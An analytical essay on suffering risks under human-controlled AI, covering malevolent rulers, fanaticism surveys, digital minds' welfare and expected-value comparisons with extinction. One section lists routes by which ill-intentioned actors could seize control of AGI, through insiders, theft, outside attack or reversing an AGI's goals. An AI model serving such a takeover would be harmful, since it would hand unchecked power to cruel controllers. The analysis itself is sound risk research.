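| 4.5% | 4.5% | 12% | 32% | 82% |

Sanz-García and colleagues found psychopathy in 12.9% of people in samples from certain professional groups, including managers and executives, compared with 4.5% of adults generally. A k of about 3 would give that difference. But k could be different for heads of state, who go through several rounds of selection. If three rounds each favoured malevolent people threefold, k would be 27, and a trait found in 1% of the public would appear in about 21% of the people selected.

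Evidence about politicians supports the same conclusion but is thinner. Maier and colleagues (2022) gave candidates for German state parliaments a six-question test of the dark factor. On a scale from 1 to 5, the candidates scored roughly 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students. Candidates and students differ in many other ways, and the test relied on self-reports.

There are good reasons to expect k to be above 1. Narcissists and Machiavellians want power more than most people do, and narcissists often seem charming at first. Other people are also bad at spotting the danger. Truman thought Stalin would keep his agreements, and Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long. But impulsive psychopathy is associated more with prison and homelessness than with high office, and narcissists can lose support once colleagues get to know them. In a longitudinal study of 1,526 people, narcissism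 was only weakly positively associated with supervising others at work.

The evidence that sadism draws people to power is weaker still. Early studies linked sadism to a desire for dominance, but *What is malevolence?* cautions that its overlap with the other dark traits may explain the link. If so, sadists seek power because of those other traits rather than their cruelty. The k for cruelty would then be smaller than the k for narcissism, and applying the 3 from the study of managers to sadists would probably overstate the risk.

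Institutions also change k. Althaus and Baumann point out that rulers chosen by lottery or heredity are as likely to be malevolent as everyone else, so k is 1. Good screening could push k below 1. They think it plausible that democracies favour more trustworthy leaders and revolutions less trustworthy ones. In a state like North Korea, selection may be so strong that the prevalence of malevolence in the public hardly matters.

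AI could raise or lower k. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that malevolent people and fanatics might be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt an AI-enabled coup, because a takeover with little bloodshed could tempt people who would never order a massacre. But a sadist with obedient AI would not need human accomplices, who could refuse to help. Rulers who doubt their own judgement also have less reason to make it binding for ever, so those who seek permanent control will more often be certain of themselves.

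### People who think suffering is deserved

Ideological fanatics can want others to suffer without having any of the four traits. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts fanatical ideologies among the main causes of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and attributes 69% of deaths from mass violence in that period to fanatical actors. These are the essay's own classifications, many of which it describes as uncertain. The figures also measure how much harm fanatics do once they have power, not how often they get it.

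The essay's estimate that 6–12% of the world's people are fanatics comes from adding four groups and allowing for overlap. The groups are 200–250 million Christian fundamentalists, around 400 million radical Muslims, 50–400 million extreme ethno-nationalists, and 5–50 million communists and other left-wing extremists. The figure for radical Muslims relies on a Pew Research Center survey of 39 countries, in which answers implied that about 350 million people support the death penalty for leaving Islam. The figure for ethno-nationalists is based on almost no usable data, which is why its upper end is eight times its lower end.

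Fanatics are rarer than this among governments. The essay finds only three authoritarian states that are clearly fanatical, Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, with about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its economic output. They make up about 1.5% of the world's roughly 195 countries. Taken at face value, these figures give a k of between a quarter and a ninth, so fanatics would be less likely than other people to end up in charge. But the comparison makes the present look better than it is, because the essay applies a much looser standard to individuals than to governments. The ratio also varies widely over time. In the early 1940s, when Nazi Germany held most of Europe and Stalin ruled the Soviet Union, k would have been far higher.

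Fanaticism and malevolence overlap, so their shares can't simply be added. The leaders of fanatical movements almost always have pronounced dark traits, whereas many of their followers are ordinary people looking for meaning. A survey of followers may therefore be a poor guide to the character of whoever ends up giving the AI orders.

### Who would build a hell

Althaus reported a pilot survey in which 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that, if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish all the sinners. This is weak evidence because it rests on a single question and counts tentative agreement. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a larger, later survey. The researchers questioned 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and analysed the responses of the 1,084 who met their inclusion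 criteria.

One statement was that if hell did not exist, or stopped existing, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". Another was that the world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever, and a third was that the respondent would create such a system if they could. Because many people answered inconsistently, the researchers counted only respondents who agreed with a statement, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and separately said that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever.

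| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| We should create hell if it does not exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system of endless pain | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Religion alone doesn't explain the pattern. Most people in China are atheist or agnostic, yet China is in the higher group, while mostly Muslim Pakistan is in the lower one. Differences in translation may account for part of it. The samples were also small. If the 1,084 people were spread evenly, each country had about 180, and chance alone could move a result of 12% by nearly five points either way. Participants came from online panels that do not represent whole countries, and some may have clicked through quickly to earn more per hour.

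Agreement that hell should be created correlated at 0.25 with a sadism scale and at between 0.26 and 0.37 with several questions about fanaticism. These correlations are modest, so other factors must explain most of the difference between people who want a hell and people who don't. Many who agreed are neither sadists nor fanatics.

Endorsing a hell on a survey is also very different from planning to build one. People give unreliable answers to abstract hypotheticals, and their answers to this one had no consequences. Even the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, known for a compassionate approach to human behaviour, opens a book with his fantasy of making Hitler suffer. Suppose that 12% of people endorse a hell and that one in a hundred of them would build it if they had the power. Then p is 0.12%, and even with a k of 10, only about 1.2% of rulers would build one. The one in a hundred is invented,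 and no survey can measure it. But it affects the result more than anything the survey did measure, since changing it to one in ten raises the share of rulers to about 11%.

Christianity and Islam both reserve judgement to God, which gives believers a particular reason not to create a hell themselves. Most would call the idea blasphemous, and according to the essay, no serious theologian is known to have proposed building a hell with technology. The worry is that a confused minority might think it their duty to make scripture come true. As a loose precedent, ISIS spent resources defending the unimportant Syrian town of Dabiq because a prophecy placed an apocalyptic battle there.

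### Would a cruel ruler stay cruel?

Cruelty rarely extends to everyone. Most people who want revenge want it on a few serious wrongdoers, and a sadist can watch only so many victims. *What is malevolence?* lists as an open question whether sadists would want suffering they could never observe. A ruler who tormented a few thousand prisoners in an otherwise happy world would be monstrous, but on many moral views that world would not be worse than extinction.

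The survey results make the limit on scope less comforting. More than half of the participants thought at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain for ever, and 1% of the people alive today is about 80 million. A quarter said 7% or more. Fanatical movements can also keep finding new enemies. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes "purity spirals", in which members prove their loyalty by demanding ever harsher measures, as in the French Revolution's Terror and Mao's Cultural Revolution.

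Abundance would probably reduce harm motivated by greed but not by hatred. Most selfish people would be satisfied with a tiny part of the universe and could be generous with the rest. Fanatics are harder to satisfy, because they may want every galaxy to conform to their ideology. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Althaus expects disputes in a rich future to be about basic values rather than practical questions such as how to create jobs, and thinks contests for status could become more common as scarcity declines. Althaus doesn't consider the bitter politics of the United States good evidence for this, because the country is very unequal as well as very rich, and material insecurity may explain the bitterness.

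A superintelligent adviser might lead a cruel ruler to see that he is wrong. Conversations with GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, reduced belief in conspiracy theories even among strong believers, which gives some reason to hope so. But the outcome depends on what the AI is designed to do. An intent-aligned AI has no reason to question a ruler's present wishes. Some theorists would rather have AI serve the wishes a person would hold after learning more and reflecting further. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* doubts that this would change a fanatic, who may wish above all to become more devout. It imagines a theocrat in 2040 who has overseen thousands of executions. If he accepted the truth, he would have to see his life's work as a series of atrocities, and an AI acting in his interests might prefer to spare him that.

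Some cruel people are more open to change than others. On average, even people who score high on dark traits rate those traits as more unpleasant than likeable, and some would change if they could. Others regard empathy as a weakness. No study has measured how common each group is among people with real power, but the proportions matter a great deal if a ruler's first wishes can become permanent.

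### Buhler's conditions

Buhler (2023), in *Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe*, lists the ways an ill-intentioned person's values could end up in control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Ill-intentioned here means valuing punishment, conflict, destruction, death or harm for its own sake. The list is therefore broader than cruelty, because it includes people who want humanity dead as well as people who want it to suffer. It starts from a leading laboratory with no bad intentions of its own, and every route assumes that somebody develops AGI.

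| Route | What has to happen |
| --- | --- |
| An independent rival | The ill-intentioned actor builds an AGI without committing crimes, and no other AGI overpowers it at once |
| Theft | The same, except that the actor needed decisive information from the leading laboratory, and stole it or got it through criminals |
| An insider | A decisive employee of the leading laboratory gives its AGI their own values |
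| The state | Someone in a political institution that can coerce the laboratory does the same |
| An outside attack | An intruder takes control of the laboratory's AGI in a way that nobody can reverse |
| Milder ill will | An actor whose values could not cause a catastrophe by themselves gets an AGI that turns them into something worse |

The last route has three versions. First, the AGI might extrapolate the actor's values to a terrible conclusion. Second, a failure of alignment might distort those values, which counts as misalignment. Third, the actor might skip alignment and reverse the goals of a well-meaning AGI, so that it works against whatever it used to value. The third version needs an AGI that cares about welfare on a large scale, since reversing the goals of an AI that values only paperclips would not make it want people to suffer.

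Buhler gives no probability for any of these conditions. Davidson's estimate of a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup within thirty years applies to two of the routes, the insider and the state. It includes plotters who would govern mildly, so the chance of a coup by ill-intentioned plotters is that figure multiplied by their share from the selection formula. With the illustrative share of 9%, the result is 0.9%. Caplan, Clare and Davidson give no separate estimates for theft, outside attacks or milder ill will that goes wrong.

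The probabilities of the steps within a route multiply, but the routes are alternatives, so their probabilities add, apart from any overlap. Five routes with a 1% chance each total about 5%, and someone who considers only a dictator will miss most of that. Each route also selects for different people, so no single value of k fits them all. A laboratory employee has to work with colleagues for years, which favours charm and self-control, whereas a thief or hacker needs neither and may have a criminal record. Buhler adds that almost the same tree describes another danger, in which the controller's values make an AGI eager for conflict with other AGIs, and the suffering results from the fighting or from threats.

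## The chance that indifferent control causes mass suffering

The voters in the rich society that runs on digital workers want nobody to suffer, and a dictator or a company's management could be just as indifferent. For such controllers to cause mass suffering, five things have to hold:

- digital minds, or other beings that cannot protect themselves, exist;
- they can suffer;
- the controller uses them in great numbers;
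- treating them humanely costs more than treating them badly;
- no rule and no sympathy prevents the harm.

Researchers have published estimates of how likely digital minds are to exist and how many there might be. They have mostly offered arguments, rather than estimates, about how much it would cost to treat digital minds humanely and how strong sympathy for them would be.

### Whether digital minds will exist

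*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports an early 2025 survey of 67 people about computer systems capable of subjective experience. They included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The survey covered only minds that can benefit or be harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human, so its figures reflect both whether digital minds exist and how much they can be harmed. The figures leave out simpler minds, which might be more numerous.

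The median participant gave a 20% chance that such a mind will exist by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. These figures may be too high, because most participants had some connection to effective altruism, AI safety or similar communities, which take the idea seriously. The median for 2040 was about 50% among the digital minds researchers and the AI specialists, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the forecasters. There were only seven forecasters, too few to tell whether their lower estimates reflected better judgement or chance.

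Caviola and Saad compare their results with a larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in which 582 AI researchers gave a median probability of 25% that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and 838 members of the American public gave 30%. These similar answers may mean that the researchers know little more about this question than the public does. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), a framework for measuring how prepared countries are for artificial sentience, still cites both surveys.

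The figures are too low in one respect for estimating the danger from human controllers, because that estimate should cover only futures in which people stay in control. The obstacle to digital minds that participants mentioned most often was a catastrophe, such as extinction or loss of control to AI, that happens before anybody builds one. If a participant who answered 65% thought there was a 20% chance that such a catastrophe would come first, the chance of digital minds in the remaining futures would be about 81%.

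For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI over the five years to 2030. One anonymous expert was more than 99.999% sure that there is no risk to AI welfare, and put the chance of AI systems that can suffer at 0.0001%, which is 200,000 times lower than the 20% from the other survey. But the same expert thought that, in this one-in-a-million case, people might at once cause many orders of magnitude more suffering than factory farming ever has. If the suffering were a million times greater, the expected amount would equal that of factory farming, so a tiny probability alone doesn't settle whether the risk matters.

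Saeri and colleagues report that experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, but these ratings provide little evidence about digital suffering. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, none of them to AI systems. To rate AI welfare, the researchers told experts to adapt the human rights column. The experts found this difficult, and some rated the harm to humans instead, so the study's main charts leave out AI welfare.

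### How many there would be

Caviola and Saad also asked how long after the first digital mind all digital minds together would have as much capacity for welfare as a given number of humans. Participants had to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system built by 2040.

| Capacity for welfare equal to | Median answer | Average, leaving out those who answered "never" |
| --- | --- | --- |
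| 1,000 humans | 1 year | 13 years |
| 1 million humans | 2 years | 33 years |
| 1 billion humans | 5 years | 89 years |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 years | 498 years |

The short medians mainly reflect how companies build AI. Training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has trained one digital mind could immediately run thousands or millions of copies. One argument in the survey responses is based on the assumption that a digital mind needs about as much computation as a human brain, roughly 10^15 operations per second, so a trillion would need 10^27. Each year, computing power for training AI grows 4.6-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective computing power grows about fourteenfold. At that rate, there might be enough computing power for a trillion minds by the time the first one exists.

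As one participant pointed out, the assumption about 2040 inflates these speeds, because if somebody builds a digital mind that early, digital minds are presumably easy to build. The medians therefore do not apply to futures in which the first digital mind takes a century of work.

Shiller (2026) gives a different count in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, which looks at AI systems with observable traits such as lasting goals, a stable personality and general intelligence, whether or not they feel anything. Shiller expects there could be hundreds of millions of them by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty range of several orders of magnitude. Estimating suffering requires multiplying these counts by the chance that such systems can suffer.

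In the median case of Shiller's forecast, most of these systems are virtual friends, personal secretaries and characters in games. The average depends much more on unlikely futures with enormous numbers of systems, where most are participants in simulations or replacements for office workers. Users may become attached to a virtual friend, but a participant in a simulation may never interact with a human. People may therefore have the least sympathy for digital minds in the futures that have the most of them.

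Simulated organisms and wild animals could suffer as well as digital workers. DiGiovanni suggests that an advanced civilisation might simulate the evolution of life in detail, for example to predict how other civilisations behave. These simulations could contain many generations of suffering organisms. People who value untouched nature might also spread wildlife to other planets, along with predation and disease.

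### What humane treatment would cost

Nobody has published an estimate of how much more it would cost to run digital minds without suffering. The nearest evidence comes from Caviola and Saad, who asked people about the total welfare of all digital minds ten years after the first one. Of the 52 people who answered, 20% expected it to be negative. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), the median answer was 5 and the average 4.4.

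The 20% is the share of experts who leaned towards a negative total, not the probability of mass suffering. Some of those experts may have thought a positive total nearly as likely. A positive total can also include mass suffering. If 1% of a trillion minds were in agony and the rest were content, the total might be well above zero even though ten billion minds were suffering.

The participants' reasons are more useful than their average estimate. Happy digital minds might work and sell better, and designers might be able to link success at a task to pleasure. But developers may care only about usefulness and obedience, much of the work may be monotonous, and training could be painful if it relies on something like punishment. The median participant thought only 10% of digital minds' welfare would come before release, but a few thought that most of the minds' strong feelings might occur in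 training.

A company could avoid causing mass suffering by building AI workers that feel nothing. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) argues for doing this deliberately, and says that today's AI may already have no experiences. But scientists don't agree on a theory of consciousness, so nobody can prove it. An indifferent company has little reason to try to build such workers, and even a company that cares would not know whether it had succeeded.

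Althaus worries mainly about rulers who want others to suffer, and is more hopeful about selfish ones. Most people care somewhat about animals, but not enough to give up meat. Althaus hopes that technology will let people give up much less to avoid causing suffering, so that even weak concern is enough.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that technology can also make new cruelties profitable, as factory farming did by producing cheaper meat in a morally worse way. In the commenter's hypothetical example for AI, subjecting AI systems to painful stimuli turns out to be the most effective way to align them. The commenter saw no general trend towards kindness, even if something humane replaces factory farming.

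Some people already defend a milder version of the worry about alignment. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports the argument that safety and welfare may conflict because many safety tests deceive an AI system about its situation, which would be ethically troubling if the system had interests. The paper's own claim is that states resembling welfare affect how AI systems behave, which would give even an indifferent developer a reason to pay attention to them. Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey disagreed about whether the two goals would mostly support or obstruct each other.

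Althaus agreed that there is no strong reason to think technological progress improves people's morality, and admitted worrying more about incidental s-risks than most people who work on s-risks. But Althaus added that a selfish ruler, unlike one who wants suffering, can be bargained with. For example, if a humane method costs a company 2% of its output, people who care could pay it slightly more than that to switch.

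This bargaining can work only if some people know about the suffering, can check that it has stopped and have something to offer. Such people might exist in a rich democracy, but under a dictator who owns everything, nobody else would have anything to trade. Payments could also backfire, because a controller who learns that others will pay to prevent suffering has a reason to threaten more of it.

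The hopeful argument is strongest for existing cruelties, since inventors have time to find substitutes, while the reply is strongest for future ones. Both can be right, in which case a lot depends on whether control becomes permanent before people find substitutes.

### Whether rules or sympathy would prevent the harm

Caviola and Saad asked experts what the public would think ten years after the first digital mind. The median expert expected 60% of citizens to believe that digital minds exist, 50% to support basic protection from harm, and 30% to support civil rights such as self-ownership. Most also expected the public to greatly underestimate how much digital minds could be benefited or harmed.

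Support from half the public may not lead to a law or change what people buy. Some people condemn conditions on factory farms but still buy the meat. Digital minds could argue for their own protection, and the median expert estimated an 80% chance that 10,000 or more of them would persistently claim a right to legal protection. But companies have an incentive to train them not to make such claims. At the time of the survey, Caviola and Saad knew of no government with a plan for digital minds, and of only one leading AI company, Anthropic, that had begun to assess the welfare of its systems.

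All these answers are about citizens, but after a human takeover the ruler's sympathy would matter much more. The median expert also saw only a 27.5% chance that digital minds will arrive before artificial general intelligence (AGI). If AGI also makes it possible to entrench a regime, the rules could become permanent before anyone has lived alongside a digital mind, and sympathy that took a decade to develop would come too late to change them.

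### Slavery and factory farming as precedents

People who write about indifference often point to slavery and factory farming instead of giving numerical estimates. DiGiovanni thinks factory farming has plausibly caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history. The number of land animals killed for meat rose from at least 10 billion a year in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. Few of the people who paid for this meat wanted any animal to suffer.

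These cases show that indifference and profit can cause suffering on an enormous scale, but not how often they do, because writers choose the cases that turned out terribly. A proper forecast would also count the profitable cruelties that people refused to adopt or banned early, and nobody has compiled a list of those.

The precedents also provide no evidence on most of the uncertain conditions, because slavery and animal farming already met them. Slaves and farm animals existed in great numbers, could suffer, and were profitable to exploit. The suffering of slaves is plain, and *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a first attempt to put probabilities on consciousness, strongly favours the view that chickens are conscious. The precedents show that sympathy often fails under these conditions. That should alarm anyone who is sure that digital minds will suffer and that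 humane treatment will be expensive, but the precedents don't justify being sure of either.

The comparison is imperfect even as evidence about sympathy. Farmers can breed chickens, but they did not choose whether chickens would feel pain, whereas engineers might be able to choose for digital minds. Unlike animals, digital minds could also speak for themselves, but slaves could speak too, and slavery lasted for centuries. Its legal abolition gives reason for hope, though it depended on people being able to change the rules, which permanent control might prevent.

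### Putting the conditions together

The following table shows how the conditions combine for two imaginary forecasters, using invented inputs. Both forecasters assume that humans stay in control, and each row is conditional on the rows above it.

| Condition | Optimist | Pessimist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital minds that can suffer exist | 50% | 90% |
| Controllers use them in great numbers | 50% | 90% |
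| Humane treatment costs noticeably more | 20% | 70% |
| No rule or sympathy prevents the harm | 20% | 60% |
| All four | 1% | 34% |

These are estimates of the chance of mass suffering, not of an outcome worse than extinction. For comparison, the forecaster Peter Wildeford puts a 6% chance on a future that is good for humans but includes another moral disaster, which need not involve digital minds.

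The pessimist's answer is 34 times the optimist's. Their disagreement about whether digital minds will exist, and how many, accounts for a factor of about three. Their disagreement about the cost of humane treatment and the strength of sympathy accounts for a factor of about ten, but these two questions have the least published evidence. The two are linked, because people who would pay 1% more for humane labour might refuse to pay 50% more.

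## From probability to expected suffering

The optimist's 1% and the pessimist's 34% are probabilities that mass suffering happens at all, so a future with a billion suffering minds counts the same as one with a trillion times as many. Expected disvalue also depends on the amount of suffering. Writers on s-risks discuss amounts so large that a one-in-several-thousand chance of them could matter more than a one-in-ten chance of something smaller. Whether it does depends mainly on how fast the probability falls as the suffering grows, and on how much weight a miserable life gets relative to a happy one.

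### How large the amounts could be

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor give a hypothetical example in which some event creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. Only one being in ten billion is unhappy, so the future is still good unless a single unhappy life outweighs ten billion happy lives. But 10^25 is about a hundred trillion times the number of people who have ever lived, and Althaus and Gloor count the event as an s-risk.

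The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in 2014 that the far future could contain 10^58 centuries of simulated human life. This is a guess about how many lives are possible, not a forecast, and it does not assume that any of them are unhappy. If a cruel controller used one part in 10^30 of the resources needed to simulate those lives to hurt simulated people, the result would be 10^28 centuries of suffering.

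With numbers this large, even tiny probabilities matter. If the 10^25 unhappy beings had a one in a million billion chance of existing, the expected number of victims would be ten billion, more than the number of people alive today.

Counting lives leaves out how much each one suffers. Knutsson (2025) warns in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering* that future suffering could be more intense than any possible now, because new beings might have a greater capacity for it or torturers might find more effective methods.

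*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) gives a reason why deliberate cruelty might produce more suffering than indifference from the same resources. A digital worker is designed for its task, and its feelings are a by-product. A mind designed to feel as much as possible could be orders of magnitude more efficient at producing feeling. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, only part of that supports conscious experience, and very little of it goes into the most intense moments. If minds designed for intense feeling are possible, a few sadists might account for more expected suffering than many indifferent rulers. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, however, expect future people to build far more minds for bliss than for agony.

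None of the estimates for AI under human control multiplies a probability by an amount of suffering. Althaus gives "perhaps even more than 1%" for astronomical suffering but doesn't say how much, and DiGiovanni gives neither a probability nor an amount. Brauner and Grosse-Holz come closest to a complete calculation, but they use what they call wild guesses, which cover all future agents, whether or not they use AI to rule.

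### Why the worst cases may dominate

DiGiovanni argues that people who want to reduce suffering should concentrate on the worst futures. DiGiovanni assumes that a fairly small set of causes accounts for a large fraction of expected suffering, and that moving from a worst case to a typical future would prevent many times more suffering than moving from a typical future to one with none. But DiGiovanni also says the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction.

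These claims are compatible, as an invented example shows. Imagine 1,000 possible futures, all equally likely, that fall into four groups.

| Number of futures | Suffering in each | Suffering in the whole group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 900 | 1 | 900 |
| 90 | 100 | 9,000 |
| 9 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The single worst future accounts for 91% of the suffering. If humanity dies out in 100 of the 900 mildest futures, extinction is a hundred times as likely as the worst future but adds almost nothing to the total suffering.

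The worst group contributes the most expected suffering because each group is about a tenth as likely as the one before it but a hundred times as bad. This result depends on the numbers in the second column. If each group were only ten times as bad as the one before it, all four would contribute about equally. If each were only three times as bad, the mildest would contribute the most.

Nobody can measure either rate for s-risks, since none has ever happened. DiGiovanni's reasons for expecting the worst cases to dominate are indirect. First, people in a future without an s-risk may end severe suffering anyway, because they will have better technology and, judging by past gains in health and in concern for others, will want to use it. That would leave little to improve in a typical future, though DiGiovanni is less sure that future people will help wild animals. Second, the universe seems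 to contain little suffering now compared with what a spacefaring civilisation could create.

The main reasons for doubt are that there is no direct evidence for s-risks and that most agents have goals other than causing suffering. DiGiovanni accepts both points but replies that advancing technology lets powerful agents cause far more suffering whenever they have an incentive to, even if they don't want suffering for its own sake.

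If the worst cases do dominate, the typical dictator is a poor guide to expected suffering under human control. Studying how most autocrats govern would inform only the first row of the table, while the total would depend mostly on the number that forecasters know least about. In the example, making the worst future ten times less likely would cut expected suffering more than fivefold, and no existing evidence could distinguish between the two probabilities.

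### A break-even calculation

The earlier figures allow only an illustrative comparison with extinction. Clare's revised estimate of the chance of permanent rule is 0.31% before rounding. If 1% of the public is malevolent and malevolent people are ten times as likely as others to gain power, about 9% of rulers would be malevolent. Multiplying the two gives about a 0.03% chance, or 1 in 3,500, of permanent rule by a malevolent ruler.

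Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of human extinction over the same period is 10%. That is 350 times the chance of permanent rule by a malevolent person. Permanent malevolent rule would then have the larger expected disvalue only if it were, on average, more than 350 times as bad as extinction.

That average may hide large differences between malevolent rulers. If only one in a hundred caused suffering on a vast scale, and the others did little worse than ordinary autocrats, that one ruler's reign would have to be about 35,000 times as bad as extinction to produce that average.

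Multiplying 0.31% by 9% also assumes that malevolence has no effect on whether a ruler's control lasts. Malevolence might make control more likely to last, since rulers with few self-doubts are more eager to make their decisions permanent, or less likely, since cruelty creates enemies. The next table keeps the overall chance of permanent rule at 0.31% and varies how likely malevolent rulers are to keep control.

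| Malevolent rulers' chance of lasting, compared with other rulers' | Malevolent share of permanent rulers | Chance of permanent malevolent rule | How many times as bad as extinction it must be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A third | 3% | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| The same | 9% | 1 in 3,500 | 350 |
| Three times | 23% | 1 in 1,400 | 140 |
| Ten times | 50% | 1 in 640 | 64 |

The amount of suffering may also depend on how long the rule lasts, since very powerful AI would make it easier both to entrench a regime and to create huge numbers of victims. If nearly all the permanent regimes and nearly all the opportunities for vast suffering fall in the same tenth of possible futures, multiplying the overall averages would understate expected suffering about tenfold. Treating the factors as independent is therefore more likely to make the break-even number too high than too low, unless cruelty makes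 regimes much more fragile.

### What counts as 350 times as bad

Whether any future could be 350 times as bad as extinction is mostly a moral question. Suppose the future that people would otherwise have contains no suffering and has a value of 1. Extinction has a value of 0, so the loss is 1. A future in which a ruler creates misery has a value below 0, and the loss is 1 plus the disvalue of that misery.

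| Moral view | Misery under the ruler, compared with the happiness that would otherwise exist | Loss, if the loss from extinction is 1 | Larger expected disvalue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classical utilitarian | Equal | 2 | Extinction, by 175 times |
| Classical utilitarian | 1,000 times as much | 1,001 | Malevolent rule, by about 3 times |
| Suffering counts 10 times as much as happiness | Equal | 11 | Extinction, by about 32 times |
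| Suffering counts 1,000 times as much as happiness | Equal | 1,001 | Malevolent rule, by about 3 times |
| Some suffering has absolute priority | Any amount of that suffering | No finite number | Malevolent rule, if it adds to that suffering |

For a classical utilitarian, a ruler who turned a happy universe into an equally miserable one would be only twice as bad as extinction. Malevolent rule can have greater expected disvalue than extinction only if people would otherwise have used their opportunities poorly. That is possible, since a ruler intent on cruelty might devote every available resource to causing suffering, whereas an ordinary society would spend most of its resources on things other than producing happiness.

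The classical answer therefore depends on how good the ordinary future is likely to be. Some effective altruists have estimated that the future will contain a million times as much happiness as suffering. Althaus and Gloor think this is far too high, because so extreme a ratio would need an enormous amount of evidence. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* averages several sets of quantified estimates, takes account of other people's views, and concludes that the expected value of human expansion is "not highly positive". Kruus argues in *Axiological Cluelessness* that we seem to be largely or completely ignorant of the long-term future's net value. If the value of the ordinary future is close to zero, almost any misery is at least 350 times as large. If it is below zero, extinction is not a loss on this measure, and the comparison no longer works.

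Brauner and Grosse-Holz use invented values for the settlement of space to show how much the moral view matters. A future controlled by good people is worth 100 on a balanced view and −10 on a view that focuses on preventing bad things. A future controlled by indifferent actors is worth −5 and −100 respectively. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected value is 47.5 on the balanced view and −55 on the other. Two people who agree on every fact can therefore disagree about whether the future is worth having.

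The ability to reverse expansion, which many people hope later generations could use if it turned out to be a mistake, protects people least when those in power don't care, as under a cruel or indifferent dictator. In the same example, good actors who came to hold the disvalue-focused view would stop, raising their −10 to 0, but indifferent actors would carry on and the −100 would remain.

On moral views that do not count the absence of future happy people as a loss, extinction is bad mainly because about eight billion people die. If a lifetime of misery is as bad as a death, an outcome 350 times as bad as extinction would involve 2.8 trillion miserable lives. A ruler who kept all eight billion people on Earth miserable would need 350 lifetimes, or about 28,000 years, to reach that number. A ruler with digital victims could reach it much sooner, and 10^25 victims would be more than three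 trillion times as many as 2.8 trillion.

### Views that refuse to trade

On a lexical view, some forms of suffering are so bad that no amount of happiness can make up for them, so a 1 in 3,500 chance of adding to such suffering outweighs any chance of losing happiness. The probabilities still matter, because extinction could also involve agony for billions of people, and someone who holds a lexical view has to compare the expected amounts of extreme suffering on each side.

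In a 2021 reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, DiGiovanni defends strong priority for suffering with a thought experiment called the Very Repugnant Conclusion. One world contains a large population of very happy people and no suffering. Another contains an even larger population in pure agony, plus an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living. If happiness and suffering simply add up, the second world is better as long as it has enough of those barely good lives. This holds even if suffering counts a thousand times as heavily, because a world with a thousand times as many barely good lives would still be better. DiGiovanni sees this as a reason to think some suffering cannot be outweighed.

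Lexical views also face a serious objection, because they imply that a mediocre world is better than a near-utopia with a one in a trillion trillion chance of a single experience of the worst kind. DiGiovanni replies that views which allow trade-offs also let tiny chances dominate when the possible gain is large enough. This weakens the objection as a reason to prefer those views, but both kinds of view still have a problem with tiny probabilities.

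Under some lexical views, extinction can be better than most futures in which humanity survives. DiGiovanni firmly rejects trying to cause extinction, because doing so would discredit the cause of reducing suffering and betray people with other values, and failed attempts could cause catastrophes that leave survivors worse off. DiGiovanni instead recommends working to reduce s-risks and improve cooperation.

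Knutsson's approach uses ideas from the ethics of risk about who bears a danger, who benefits, and whether anyone consented, rather than relying on totals. It seems right to drive a little less carefully than usual to get a badly injured person to hospital, even though this slightly raises the danger to pedestrians. Doing so only to make someone's pleasure more intense seems wrong, because the pleasure is a "pure benefit", one that does not reduce anything bad.

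To Knutsson, settling space to create happy lives seems more like the second case. The people who would suffer in a bad future cannot consent, and they would not be the people who would have been happy in a good one. Knutsson concludes that measures to prevent extinction should generally also reduce the risk of severe large-scale suffering, or at least not increase it. Applied to AI, this would count against making systems more obedient if that gave power to a cruel controller, even if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than it raised the chance of such suffering.

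Someone who prefers to compare totals could object that nearly everything people do, including having a child or curing a disease, exposes future people to some risk. Knutsson's argument includes no probabilities and no threshold for how much risk is too much, so it can't show whether a 1 in 3,500 chance is acceptable.

Another alternative is to keep the same estimates but combine them differently. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew, 2022) argues that people who judge actions by their consequences should use a risk-sensitive decision rule, which can give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. Such rules sometimes favour hastening human extinction, even when the expected value of the future is positive.

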